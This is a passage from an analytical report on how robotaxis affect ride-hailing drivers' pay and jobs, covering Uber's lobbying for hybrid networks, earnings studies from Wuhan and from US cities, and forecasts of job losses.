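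Waymo supported opening the market on terms that favoured large companies. The original bill, which it backed, set a $1 million application fee and a $5 million permit fee. For an operator with 200 cars, that comes to $30,000 a car, which Alphabet can pay much more easily than a start-up can. The Financial Times reported that Waymo favoured high permit fees for new operators, according to IT之家. The November version cut the total for 200 cars to $165,000.

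The companies are also fighting over federal law. Waymo spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier and close to what Uber spent, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026).

### Uber and the unions

Uber spent years fighting laws that unions supported, but now it sometimes argues alongside unions. Manny Pastreich, who leads 32BJ SEIU, a New York service workers' union, told the Financial Times that the two sides had occasionally wanted the same thing and that their pressure had helped delay robotaxis. Sellers adds that Pastreich doesn't expect Uber's support to last. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, acknowledged that the change looks odd, but wrote that the company had learned from its early conflicts with cities and now has dozens of agreements with labour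 groups.

The interests of Uber and the unions overlap only partly. Many unions want to keep robotaxis out or limit their number, whereas Uber wants them to operate through its app. The Teamsters, who represent many professional drivers, opposed the Washington bill because of job losses. By July, bills to allow autonomous vehicles had failed in at least seven states, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*, which credits unions with much of the resistance. Uber may have helped, but the unions would have fought these bills without it.

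A former Uber executive, speaking anonymously, told the Financial Times, "For AVs to scale, drivers have to lose." That opinion goes further than Uber's policy paper, which expects AVs and drivers to work side by side for years, but it explains Pastreich's caution. If Uber's robotaxi partners were ready to enter New York in large numbers, the company would have much less reason to help the union delay them.

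### What Uber gains from the rule

Uber says it is protecting drivers and passengers. Whatever its reasons for proposing the rule, the New Jersey draft would have kept a robotaxi company from taking most of the state's rides in its first three years, giving drivers time to save money or look for other work.

Uber's other choices make concern for drivers a weak explanation for its lobbying, though. In mid-2026 it joined Lyft in a federal lawsuit against a New York City law that would stop platforms from cutting off drivers without just cause and advance notice. According to The Rideshare Guy, Uber argues that the law is unconstitutional and would force it to keep people accused of misconduct. That objection may be sincere, but Uber is opposing a law that would give individual drivers a right they could use against it. It has campaigned much harder for the hybrid requirement, which would burden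 Uber less because it would mostly restrict competitors.

A wish to delay robotaxis better explains Uber's lobbying. A three-year pilot that began in 2027 would last until 2030, when Uber hopes to have robotaxis in dozens of cities and to carry more autonomous rides than any other company. Khosrowshahi also said in August that robotaxis should spread in a "slower" and "more deliberate" way than AI has, to avoid a public backlash, according to Yildirim. A slower pace would suit Uber even if nobody objected to robotaxis, because its partners are years behind Waymo.

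But delay doesn't explain why Correoso wanted the human option written into law, or why Uber plans to promote the hybrid model in other states. Sachin Kansal, Uber's chief product officer, said the company is "not in the race to be an L4 autonomy provider", meaning a maker of cars that drive themselves within a defined area, but is "laying down the race tracks" so that it can work with many such makers. If every robotaxi company needed a network of human drivers, most would have to come to Uber or Lyft, and Uber could collect its share of rides indefinitely. Rogers calls this "regulatory capture", the use of regulation to serve a company's interests.

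The bargaining example suggests what such a position would be worth. A company like Waymo would want at least $12.22 a trip if it had its own app, but could cover the costs of the car and its operation at $8.45 if it didn't, so Uber could save up to $3.77 more per trip. The real gain would be smaller because Waymo could also take its cars to Lyft or build a driver network.

The best explanation for Uber's proposal therefore seems to be that the company wants a lasting place between passengers and robotaxis, with delay as a secondary benefit. Duff's test supports this explanation. Uber would be unlikely to consider the rule a failure if, after three years, every robotaxi in New Jersey were on its app and drivers had still lost most of their trips.

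Uber's warning about monopoly is still worth taking seriously. Lian and van Ryzin's results on fares, described earlier, support letting robotaxis and drivers share a platform. But if the law sent nearly every robotaxi company to Uber, it could replace Waymo's market power with Uber's, which might make little difference to passengers.

### Robotaxis that belong to individuals

Uber's bargaining problem would largely disappear if thousands of private owners rented out their robotaxis through the app, as described earlier. Uber would take a share of each fare, as it does now, and the owner would keep the rest. Uber could still operate without owning a fleet, and each owner would have as little bargaining power as a driver has today.

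Wang and colleagues model a platform that sets an hourly rental price for each part of a city. Private owners add their cars to the fleet if the price meets their minimum. If 1,000 owners have minimums spread evenly between $2 and $10 an hour, the platform gets 250 cars by paying $4 and 500 by paying $6. At $6, a car costs $18 to rent for a three-hour rush, plus electricity and other running costs. A driver earning the average gig wage of $17.06 would cost $51 for the same period, and the $100,000 robotaxi in the earlier example has fixed costs of $87 a day. Private cars could therefore take over the busy hours, when platforms now have the best reason to keep human drivers.

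The gains shrink when owners need their cars for their own trips at rush hour, and also if they insist on a large safety margin for getting their cars back or if the cars have to drive a long way empty. In Wang and colleagues' model of Chicago, cars could meet heavy demand downtown while service stayed fairly good in some outlying areas, where fewer passengers competed for them.

The people who own these cars may not be the drivers who lost work. One contributor to the New Jersey Globe plans to buy several Tesla Cybercabs, at roughly $30,000 each, and rent them out at the Jersey Shore in summer. One Cybercab costs about as much as the average person earns through Uber in three years, before expenses. Li and Zardini find that sharing could raise or lower the number of cars people own. Some would buy a car because it could earn money, while others would give theirs up because they could easily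 rent one. If the first group mostly bought cars just to rent them out, the money that now goes to drivers would go to people with savings or good credit.

Uber isn't guaranteed a place in this business either. Tesla controls the software in its cars, so it could keep them off every app but its own. Lyft has tried to avoid that problem through a deal, announced in October 2025, with Tensor, a start-up developing a self-driving car for private buyers. Owners would be able to offer their cars through Lyft.

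Lawmakers have barely begun to deal with private robotaxis. Allen's first bill would have required developers of self-driving systems for private cars to register with the city and accept liability for crashes. The revised version replaced those rules with a study due by 2028.

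## What has happened to drivers' pay and work where robotaxis operate?

Uber bases its case for hybrid networks partly on claims about drivers' pay. In its policy paper, Uber says that drivers' earnings "have stayed consistent" in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where robotaxis joined its app, but that hourly earnings fell in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where drivers compete with Waymo's own app. Uber gives no figures for any of the five cities.

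Outside data support only part of this. In the year to July 2025, drivers' hourly pay also fell in Austin and Phoenix, and it fell more in Austin than in Los Angeles. But by mid-2026, drivers in San Francisco were earning more per quarter than two years before. The most direct estimate of robotaxis' effect on drivers' income, from Wuhan in central China, is a fall of about 11%.

### Taxi drivers in Wuhan

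Yu et al. studied what happened to Wuhan's taxi drivers when Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, arrived, using over 200,000 daily observations of drivers and their income.

Comparing income before and after the robotaxis arrived would have been misleading, because it also changes with the season, the economy and the number of other drivers. The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences design. This takes the change in income among drivers who face robotaxis and subtracts the change among similar drivers who don't:

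Effect = (exposed drivers' income after − before) − (comparison drivers' income after − before)

Suppose exposed drivers' pay fell from 400 yuan a day to 350, while comparison drivers' pay fell from 400 to 394. The exposed drivers lost 50 yuan but would probably have lost 6 anyway, so robotaxis cost them 44 yuan, or 11%. The method works only if both groups' pay would have changed in the same way without robotaxis.

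Yu et al. estimate that robotaxis cut taxi drivers' average daily income by 10.9% in the short run, probably because fewer people wanted taxis. They also surveyed drivers and found that robotaxis led to longer hours, more stress and lower job satisfaction, and encouraged drivers to look for other work. Because hours rose, income per hour fell by more than 10.9%. A driver whose daily income fell by 10.9% while their hours rose from ten to eleven would have earned 19% less per hour.

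The estimate is surprisingly large for the number of robotaxi rides. China Policy, a consultancy, put robotaxi orders in Wuhan at 3,900 a day in 2024 and projected 16,800 by the end of that year. It equated the projected figure to a 4.3% share, and on that measure 3,900 orders is about 1%. Fortune (2024) reported about 24,000 taxi drivers in the city, so even if all 16,800 orders came from taxis, each driver would lose an average of only 0.7 trips a day. The loss would be smaller than that because some of those passengers would otherwise have taken a ride-hailing car or a bus.

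Fixed costs could explain part of the gap, because many Chinese taxi drivers pay their company a set fee for the car. If a driver takes in 500 yuan in fares and has 250 yuan in fixed costs, a 4.3% drop in fares cuts take-home pay by 8.6%. Robotaxis were probably also concentrated in some districts, where they could have taken a much larger share of trips.

Robotaxis' low fares may also have hurt taxi drivers, who may have had to accept less even from the passengers they kept. One passenger interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said a trip that cost about 30 yuan by taxi cost seven or eight with Apollo Go, and another mentioned coupons for 30% or 40% off.

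They also faced many more human competitors. According to a 2024 Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, the number of registered ride-hailing drivers in China had risen from 4.4 million to 7 million in two years. One of them, Liu Yi of Wuhan, had started driving part-time that year because construction work had slowed. The study's design should remove the effect of new drivers if the comparison drivers faced the same increase. But if the number of drivers grew faster in Wuhan than where the comparison drivers worked, the estimate would attribute some of the harm caused by new drivers to robotaxis.

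American drivers may fare differently. Waymo has mostly charged more than Uber, so it has not undercut drivers on price as Apollo Go did with its discounts. Lin, Dong and Tang (2025), in *How Urban Planning and Governance Reshape Future Mobility*, also found that Apollo Go had expanded faster and covered a larger area in Wuhan than Waymo had in San Francisco. They attribute this more to government support and business models than to the technology.

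### Three comparisons of American cities

Gridwise, a company that tracks gig workers' earnings, has compared robotaxi cities with the rest of the United States three times. The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* describes the 2025 comparison. Gridwise published another in January 2026 (Gridwise Analytics, 2026). The latest, *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, includes data through the second quarter of 2026.

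| | 2025 release | January 2026 release | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Phoenix | The same four and Atlanta | The same five |
| Period | July 2024 to July 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2024 to fourth quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 |
| Main measure | Drivers' hourly pay | Trips per hour | Platform fee rate |
| Robotaxi cities | Down 3.8% to 6.9% | Down 5.32% | Down 17.6% |
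| National comparison | Up 1.0% | Down 2.56% | Up 6.9% |

The January release uses data from the start of 2024 onward, but Quartz reports that the fall in trips per hour was between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. Gridwise's records cover over 800 million trips, though drivers who track their earnings probably work more than most.

A Morningstar analyst quoted by KQED puts AVs at less than 1% of trips nationally, so the national figures fairly represent ride-hailing without robotaxis. But they are a poor guide to what would have happened in San Francisco or Phoenix without Waymo, because those cities have their own economies, laws and supply of drivers. Gridwise says its comparison can't separate the effect of AVs from other factors.

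Gig workers' earnings also fell in many places without robotaxis. The Rideshare Guy reports a decline in 12 of 15 large American metropolitan areas in 2025. At least seven of those 12 were not among Gridwise's five robotaxi cities.

The results by city suggest that drivers lost money in different ways:

| City | Hourly pay, July 2024 to July 2025 | Utilisation, same period | Platform fee rate, second quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 |
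|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −3.1% | −46.3% |
| Austin | −5.3% | +1.3% | −18.4% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −8.6% | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | +1.4% | −12.9% |
| Atlanta | Not included | Not included | −28.7% |
| National comparison | +1.0% | −2.9% | +6.9% |

Drivers in Austin and Phoenix earned less per hour even though they spent slightly more of their time with passengers, so a shortage of trips can't explain the drop. A better explanation is that the platforms cut incentive pay per trip, by 47% nationwide, by more than 64% in Phoenix and Los Angeles, and by about 33% in Austin. Platforms can do this when they have plenty of drivers. Robotaxis could have helped to create that surplus, but the cuts happened across the country, not only where robotaxis operate. In Los Angeles, drivers also waited longer between trips.

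Veteran drivers in Austin told The Rideshare Guy about far worse losses, with some saying their earnings had fallen by 30% to 40% in a year. Their accounts could be accurate even if the average driver in the city lost much less. At the daily trip counts given earlier, Waymo's roughly 100 cars in Austin completed about as many trips as 240 human drivers, which is enough to hurt people who drive the same central streets without changing the citywide average much. The drivers may also have cut their hours, in which case their total earnings would have fallen by more than their hourly pay did.

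### Fewer, longer trips

The drop in trips was clearer by late 2025, when trips per hour fell faster in four of the five cities than they did nationally, and by nearly 10% in Los Angeles. Drivers' hourly pay before expenses fell in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco but rose by about 2% nationwide.

Drivers' remaining trips also seem to have become longer. Quartz reports that utilisation fell by 2.5% in the robotaxi cities, while trips per hour fell by twice as much. Utilisation is the number of trips per hour multiplied by the time each one takes, so the average trip must have lasted about 3% longer. The same calculation for the whole country gives an increase of only 0.5%.

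Robotaxis may therefore be taking short city trips and leaving drivers the longer ones. Waymo's rides in California averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), and Waymo stayed off freeways for much of its history. A shift toward longer trips for drivers would also help explain why their pay per trip rose in most of the robotaxi cities even as they made fewer trips. Higher fares or a different mix of services could also have raised pay per trip, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

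Gridwise measures pay before drivers' expenses, so a small percentage change in its figures can mean a larger percentage change in what drivers keep. If a driver takes in $25 an hour and spends $8 of it on the car, a 6.9% fall in pay reduces what the driver keeps by about 10%. The loss would be a little smaller if the driver also drove fewer miles.

### Why pay could then rise in San Francisco

The latest figures for San Francisco look like a reversal. Between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026, the median fare stayed at $16.95, while the median platform fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip. As a share of the fare, the fee fell from 19.0% to 10.2%. Drivers' quarterly earnings rose 16%.

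Both fee rates are far below the 29.9% given earlier for Uber's rides worldwide. That rate includes money Uber spends on insurance, while Gridwise's apparently doesn't.

The lower fee can account for most of the increase in drivers' pay. If drivers had been getting $12 to $13.85 of the fare and then received the full $1.46 that the platforms gave up, their pay per trip would have risen by 11% to 12%. Each driver would then have needed about 4% more trips to earn 16% more per quarter. This is a rough check because medians don't combine exactly, but it shows that pay could have risen this much without a surge in demand.

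The platforms may have accepted less money to keep their drivers. Across the five robotaxi cities, average bonus pay rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip, while incentive pay, which Gridwise counts separately, fell from $0.41 to $0.18. Together they rose by 77%. This resembles the stage in Gao's model when a platform has lost so many drivers that it tries to keep the rest. Competition with Waymo for passengers could also have stopped the platforms from raising fares, so any increase in drivers' pay had to come out of the platforms' share.

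But the 16% increase is in pay per quarter, which depends on hours worked as well as hourly pay. If hourly pay had stayed 6.9% below its mid-2024 level, drivers would have needed 25% more hours to earn 16% more per quarter. If it had returned to that level, they would have needed 16% more hours, and if it had risen to 10% above that level, about 5% more. Quarterly earnings can therefore rise even as the job gets worse, for example when a driver works an extra day each week to make up for a bad year.

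The average can also rise because low earners leave. For example, if five drivers earn $8,000 a quarter and five earn $2,000, the average is $5,000. If two of the low earners quit, the average for the remaining eight is $5,750, a 15% increase, although none of them earns more. Part-time drivers are probably the most likely to quit when waits get longer, since they depend on the money least. Gridwise would have to follow the same people over time to rule this out.

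Drivers across the country were also earning more by then. Gridwise's *Premium rides are boosting Uber and Lyft* reports that pay per working hour rose by 7.3% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, to $24.41. Average pay per trip reached $15.78, above its 2021 peak. San Francisco's 16% rise over two years is 7.7% a year, so its drivers may have shared in a national increase. The fall in the platforms' fees there is much more unusual, because fees rose elsewhere.

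### California's insurance rules

In 2026 California reduced the insurance coverage that ride-hailing companies must buy. Lyft had told investors that it expected cheaper insurance to lower fares, bring in more passengers and keep drivers busier, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Lyft (LYFT)*, a set of notes from a 2025 conference. In its remarks on the second quarter of 2026, Lyft (2026) credited the reform with increasing demand and reducing its insurance costs. Drivers in San Francisco could therefore have become busier even if Waymo had never operated there.

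The reform is a weaker explanation for the falling fee rate. It applies in Los Angeles too, where the rate fell by only 3.3%, and it can't have lowered the rate in Atlanta or Austin. Gridwise also lists cheaper insurance as a likely reason platform fees rose nationally, since platforms can keep some of the saving.

Drivers have fared worse in Los Angeles than in San Francisco. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports that Gridwise found Los Angeles drivers working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. The two cities have the same state laws, platforms and robotaxi company, so something local must account for much of the difference. San Francisco's AI boom may have brought in enough extra passengers to make up for those Waymo took, though Gridwise's figures don't test this.

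### How steady pay can hide lost work

In some cities, Gridwise's data fit Uber's claim about shared apps. In late 2025, Austin was not among the cities where total hourly pay had fallen, although base pay, which excludes extras such as bonuses, had fallen there. Total hourly pay had fallen in Phoenix, but Phoenix is a poor test of a hybrid network because Waymo also operated its own app there.

Robotaxis may have done less harm in Austin because there were fewer of them. In 2025 Waymo had roughly ten times as many cars in the San Francisco area as in Austin. Uber would need to compare cities with similar numbers of robotaxis to show that the shared app protected its drivers.

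Uber also has some control over drivers' average earnings. According to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026), Khosrowshahi said in June that Uber was recruiting fewer drivers in Atlanta and Austin, partly to protect existing drivers' earnings. He also said on a podcast that drivers in the two cities were "making more money".

This may well be true, but robotaxis could still have reduced human work. Suppose 100 drivers share 1,500 trips a day, or 15 each. If robotaxis take 300 of the trips and 20 drivers leave without being replaced, the other 80 still make 15 trips each. Their earnings stay the same, but human drivers make 20% fewer trips in total. For drivers already on the app, slower recruitment is probably the kindest way for Uber to bring in robotaxis, but people who would otherwise have signed up lose out on work.

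The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union disagrees that things are going well, saying drivers have reported lower pay, fewer fares and longer waits since Waymo launched there in June 2025. Union spokesperson Liza Ramsey told Axios that it has no combined data, only members' accounts and screenshots of their earnings in a WhatsApp group. Ramsey also said that higher fuel, insurance and maintenance costs could play a part. Those costs reduce what drivers keep but not what the app pays them, so Khosrowshahi and the union could both be right about the same drivers.

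Atlanta's platform fee rate fell from 18.4% to 13.1% over the two years Gridwise studied. Waymo operated there for only about half of that period, so some of the fall may have happened before robotaxis arrived.

### Do robotaxis bring in new passengers?

Lyft and Uber draw opposite conclusions from San Francisco. Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, concludes that "the pie gets bigger". In *CEO David Risher's annual letter to shareholders*, Risher (2026) says that rides with Lyft's human drivers in the region grew by almost 10% in the last quarter of 2025, faster than in comparable cities. Robotaxis carried millions of passengers there that quarter. By the second quarter of 2026, Lyft's growth inside San Francisco's robotaxi area had reached about 20%, the fastest of any of its markets with AVs.

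Lyft's rides could grow even if the total number of rides in the market didn't, because Lyft may have won passengers from Uber. The later figure also includes the effect of the insurance reform. More rides don't guarantee better pay either. If rides grew by 10% and the number of drivers by 15%, each driver would have about 4% fewer trips on average. Lyft also has an interest in persuading investors that robotaxis won't ruin it.

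Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* tracked card payments in San Francisco. Between the end of 2023 and January 2025, Uber's share of spending on rides fell from 63% to below 55% and Lyft's from 35% to 31%, while Waymo's reached more than 14%. Uber and Lyft's combined share fell from 98% to about 86%, so total spending had to rise by about 14% for them to take in as much as before. Waymo has grown a great deal since then, and Hubbard reports that it completed 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier.

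The best evidence that robotaxis create demand comes from *Beyond Automation*, by Shen, Liang and colleagues, which used data from a large ride-hailing company in China. The company introduced robotaxis in one district of a major city in May 2022, and robotaxi rides cost about the same as ordinary rides. Passengers could request a robotaxi, a human driver or whichever was available. If they chose whichever was available, the platform assigned the car without regard to who the passenger was.

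The researchers compared 5,813 passengers who got at least one robotaxi with 9,407 who had asked for either kind of car but always got a driver. They followed both groups for four months before the launch and four months after. Passengers who rode in a robotaxi went on to take 23.2% more rides a week in total. Their regular rides, meaning those requested without the robotaxi option, rose by 10.2%.

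At first sight, this is good news for drivers. Passengers took an average of 0.071 more regular rides a week. In the comparison group, about 0.059 rides a week per passenger came from requests that allowed either kind of car. Even if robotaxis took every such ride in the other group, drivers would gain slightly more rides than they lost.

But some of the gain was taken from other platforms' drivers. Many passengers in the study also used Gaode, a map app that sends each request to one of several ride-hailing companies. These passengers took more rides with the robotaxi platform inside the robotaxi area and fewer with it elsewhere. Regular rides also increased among passengers who seemed to use only one app, however, which suggests that some of the demand was new.

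The assignment was also close to random only for each request, not for each person, because people who made more requests had more chances to get a robotaxi. If each request had a 10% chance, someone who made ten would have a 65% chance of joining the robotaxi group. People whose travel increased after the launch for other reasons would therefore be more likely to end up in that group, and their extra rides would be counted as an effect of the robotaxi. The two groups had followed similar trends before the launch, which reduces this concern but can't rule out the bias.

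If the 23.2% figure is right and every passenger responded in the same way, robotaxis could provide about 19% of all rides before drivers' hours fell. But the robotaxis in the study were new and few, and people may not increase their travel again once robotaxis are ordinary.

### What a decisive study would need

To measure how robotaxis affect drivers' pay and work, researchers would need to follow individual drivers across every app they use, count their waiting time and expenses, and keep track of those who quit. San Francisco's quarterly earnings figures can rise because low earners have left, and a study that lost track of those drivers could have the same problem. Official job counts are little help because they mostly leave out contractors.

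The study of Lyft's pay guarantee discussed earlier is a good model for research on robotaxis. Li and colleagues had records for individual drivers, as many as 55,219 in their largest comparison, and 13 groups that came under the policy at different times. Many effects were strongest in the first week, then weakened but did not disappear. A study of robotaxis should also run long enough to separate a brief shock from a lasting change.

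Waymo's expansion could provide a similar sequence. In August 2026 California allowed it to expand within the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego, and Waymo said the rollout would be gradual. Researchers could compare drivers in places that got robotaxis early with those in places that got them later. They would have to account for drivers who move to the next suburb when robotaxis arrive, since this would lower pay there too and make the effect look smaller than it is. They would also need the number of robotaxi trips in each neighbourhood, which the public version of California's data leaves out.

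Temporary withdrawals of robotaxis would make an even better test. Waymo stopped using California's freeways for more than two months in 2026 and began to return at the end of July. If drivers' long trips and hourly pay rose during the pause and fell after it, while pay in similar cities stayed flat, robotaxis would be the likely cause. AInauten's *Could AI take your job?*, a machine-written summary and so a weak source, describes a larger withdrawal in Wuhan, where the authorities took Apollo Go's fleet off the roads for months after several cars stopped in traffic in March 2026. If Yu et al. are right, taxi drivers' income there should then have risen by roughly as much as it had fallen.

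The platforms hold most of the records such a study would need. Uber says in its policy paper that it plans to support research on individual markets. Uber's data alone wouldn't be enough, because a driver who switched to Lyft would look the same as one who had stopped driving.

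## Which workers would lose work first, how many, and what new jobs appear?

The first drivers to lose work are those who compete with robotaxis for the same passengers, and more drivers now do. Within a week in October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, San Diego, Nashville and Orlando (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Drivers in small rural towns may not face this competition for many years.

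### Exposure by task and place

Any ranking is partly a judgement, because machines have barely begun most of this work. Going by costs and by what machines can already do, the order is roughly this:

| Kind of work | Exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rides in dense cities | Highest | Short trips on mapped streets keep a robotaxi busy |
| Airport trips | High | Demand is steady and routes repeat, but operators need the airport's permission |
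| Short meal deliveries | High among houses, low among blocks of flats | Robots and drones can make the trip, but few are in service |
| Suburban rides | Medium | Cars drive further empty between passengers |
| Grocery picking | Low for now | Someone has to find, judge and bag the goods |
| Bulky goods | Low | Small robots can't carry them, and someone has to lift them |
| Rural rides | Very low | Too few passengers to pay for mapping and a depot |
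| Passengers who need physical help | Very low | A car can't fold a wheelchair or fasten a belt |

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). More than half of them operate in two parts of California. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), a German blog post that relays Bloomberg's count, lists more than 1,200 in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, where drivers have been working and earning less since Waymo arrived. Truslow and Higgins expect robotaxis to take short, simple trips, which could let drivers choose longer or better-paid ones, but this would help drivers only if there were enough long trips for all of them.

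Airport trips could be next. Uber's policy paper says taxis used to concentrate at airports and in dense downtowns, leaving many neighbourhoods without service, and robotaxi companies have the same reason to go where the fares are. Waymo's average ride in California grew from 3.93 to 4.25 miles between the second and third quarters of 2026, and Hubbard suggests airport trips as one possible cause. Because these trips tend to be long, drivers who lost them would lose a larger share of their income than of their trips.

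Uber expects 8,000 US cities to remain unsuitable for AVs in the foreseeable future. That is about half of the roughly 15,000 cities it serves worldwide, but a small town may produce only a handful of rides a day, so these cities account for a much smaller share of drivers' work. Uber doesn't name the cities or say how long it expects them to remain unsuitable.

An outside estimate also suggests that robotaxis will reach suburbs later. In *Here at Last*, an analysis for Boston Consulting Group, Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues (2026) expect operators to target only about 20% of the area of a typical spread-out American metropolis. They estimate that covering 80% of that target would take six to ten years and would still leave 84% of the metropolis without robotaxis. But people and trips are concentrated in the target area, so the share of drivers' work exposed to competition from robotaxis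 would be far higher than 16%.

Which couriers lose work first depends more on the type of home and the size of the order than on the city, since delivery robots can drive to a house but can't climb stairs. DoorDash's Dot carries up to 30 pounds, too little for many weekly grocery orders. Automated warehouses are a bigger threat to grocery pickers, because they would let a retailer pack orders without anyone walking round a shop. If a gig worker both picks and delivers, a robot could also take over the delivery, leaving only the picking, a shorter job that pays less.

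Drivers who help disabled passengers are among the hardest to replace because, as Truslow and Higgins note, wheelchair users currently cannot secure themselves inside a vehicle.

### Full-time drivers and immigrants

Truslow and Higgins expect full-time drivers to lose the most if robotaxis cover the steady demand and leave the peaks to human drivers. Part-time drivers who work mainly at busy times would face less competition. Uber's paper predicts nearly the opposite for cities with driverless-only networks, where the people who rely most on flexible work would suffer disproportionately.

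The first prediction seems more likely while robotaxis are scarce, because full-time drivers have to work through the quiet hours, when robotaxis are most short of passengers. But part-timers can give up driving more easily, so they may leave sooner even if they lose less money.

Immigrants are also heavily exposed to job losses. Nashville Scene describes driving as an entry-level job for immigrants and people without advanced training, and The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026) makes a similar argument about London. A newcomer can start driving without local references or a long interview process, but the jobs that replace driving may have stricter hiring requirements.

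### How many drivers would lose work

Drivers as a group lose trips unless the total number of trips grows by at least as many as the robots carry.

Waymo's Californian fleet made about 51,000 rides a day in September 2026, according to Hubbard. Bloomberg counted 2,100 cars in the fleet, which works out to about 24 rides per car a day, or slightly fewer because Bloomberg's figures are minimums. At that rate, the 1,200 cars in San Francisco would make about 28,800 rides a day. Uber estimates that one AV in California does the work of about four drivers, so those cars would do the work of about 4,800 people, each of whom would otherwise average about six rides a day.

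Suppose passengers in the area took 100,000 rides a day before robotaxis arrived. That number is invented, and the result depends on how much the market has grown since:

| | Market grows 10% | Market grows 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Total rides a day | 110,000 | 135,000 |
| Robotaxi rides | 28,800 | 28,800 |
| Human-driven rides | 81,200 | 106,200 |
| Change in human-driven rides | −18,800 | +6,200 |
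| Equivalent number of drivers | −3,100 | +1,000 |

In the first case, all 16,700 drivers who shared the original rides could stay and each lose 19% of their trips, rather than 3,100 of them quitting.

The "four drivers" are mostly part-timers. Each averages six trips a day, or 42 a week. Uber's Californian drivers took four to five hours to make 15 trips in 2019 and 2020, so 42 trips would take about 13 hours. At that rate, four drivers work about 50 hours a week in total, or one and a quarter full-time jobs. If drivers now average only two trips an hour, the total is 84 hours, or just over two full-time jobs. The work lost by the 3,100 drivers in the table is therefore equivalent to roughly 1,000 to 1,600 full-time jobs.

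In a city where most drivers work long weeks, one robotaxi would replace fewer people, but each driver replaced would lose a larger share of their income.

Growth of 10%, or even 35%, might not be enough to keep San Francisco's drivers from losing trips. Goldman Sachs (2026) cites data from the research firm Yipit that put Waymo's share of the city's market at 30%. At that share, the market would have to be 43% larger than it was before robotaxis for drivers to have lost no trips. Nationally, robotaxis provide less than 1% of rides, so growth of about 1% would be enough. Drivers in San Francisco can therefore lose a lot of work without much change in the national total.

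A robotaxi company's share of vehicles is a poor guide to how much work it has taken. Hagenmaier and colleagues say robotaxis are still less than 1% of San Francisco's taxi and ride-hailing fleet. If 1% of the cars made 30% of the trips, each robotaxi would make more than 40 times as many trips as the average human-driven car. But BCG's fleet count probably includes thousands of cars whose owners rarely drive for the apps, and the sources for the fleet and trip shares may cover different areas.

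### What outside analysts forecast

Most recent forecasts cover trips, money or cars, and few cover jobs. BCG published a forecast in January 2026, and Goldman Sachs published one in April. Quartz (2026) reports a projection by S&P Global, and *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn* (Malinga, 2026) describes one by the research firm Berg Insight.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Important assumption or condition |
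|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | AVs take 5% of human-driven ride-hailing bookings in the US and Canada by 2030, or 16% in its pessimistic case | How fast AV companies expand and how many compete |
| S&P Global | AVs make about 10% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030 and half around 2041 | Robotaxi rides become over 60% cheaper than human-driven ones |
| BCG | 350,000 US robotaxis by 2035, and eventually 55% to 85% of current taxi and ride-hailing trips in rich cities | US costs fall to about 80 cents a kilometre |
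| Berg Insight | 1.53 million robotaxis worldwide by 2036 | Services spread to many more countries |

The S&P Global and BCG forecasts both depend on a robotaxi price of about $1.30 a mile. Quartz gives the median cost of a human-driven ride as $3.25 a mile, so a robotaxi that is 60% cheaper would cost $1.30. BCG's figure of 80 cents a kilometre is $1.29 a mile. BCG puts current operating costs above $8 a kilometre in some markets, far more than the single-car estimates given earlier, probably because large overheads are spread over small fleets. If costs stop falling while still well above $1.30 a mile, both forecasts will be too high.

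The forecasts differ more on timing. Lyft provided about 830 million rides in 2024. If that was a quarter of the market, Americans and Canadians took about 9 million rides a day. BCG's 350,000 driverless cars, at 18 rides a day each, would provide 6.3 million rides a day, or about 40% of all rides in 2035 if the market grew by 5% a year. S&P Global's forecast would put the driverless share at only about 28% that year if it rose steadily between 2030 and 2041.

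By Uber's ratio, the American robotaxi fleet projected by BCG would do the work of 1.4 million drivers. Fewer would lose work if cheaper rides enlarged the market. But if robotaxis made 55% of a city's trips, the market would have to more than double for human drivers to make as many trips in total as they do now. If robotaxis made 85%, the market would have to grow to nearly seven times its current size.

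Berg Insight's revenue forecast looks optimistic. The company expects robotaxi fares to total $158.7 billion in 2036, or about $104,000 per vehicle. At 18 rides a day, the average fare would have to be almost $16. That is close to current fares in the Bay Area, but BCG expects far more robotaxis in China, where rides are much cheaper, than in the United States.

The clearest estimate of job losses comes from Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024), in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*. They observed working robotaxi services, interviewed 27 experts and built cost models of a taxi company and a robotaxi company. They estimated that replacing a taxi service with a robotaxi service would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%, though the remaining jobs would tend to pay more. The result depends heavily on how many cars each worker can look after. Because the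 comparison is with traditional taxis, the estimate can't be applied directly to millions of people who drive a few hours a week.

Official job projections can miss those people too. Truslow and Higgins cite one in which the number of American taxi and ride-hailing drivers grows by more than 13%, or nearly 25,000, between 2023 and 2033. Those figures imply a starting workforce of about 190,000, so the projection must leave out most people who drive for Uber and Lyft.

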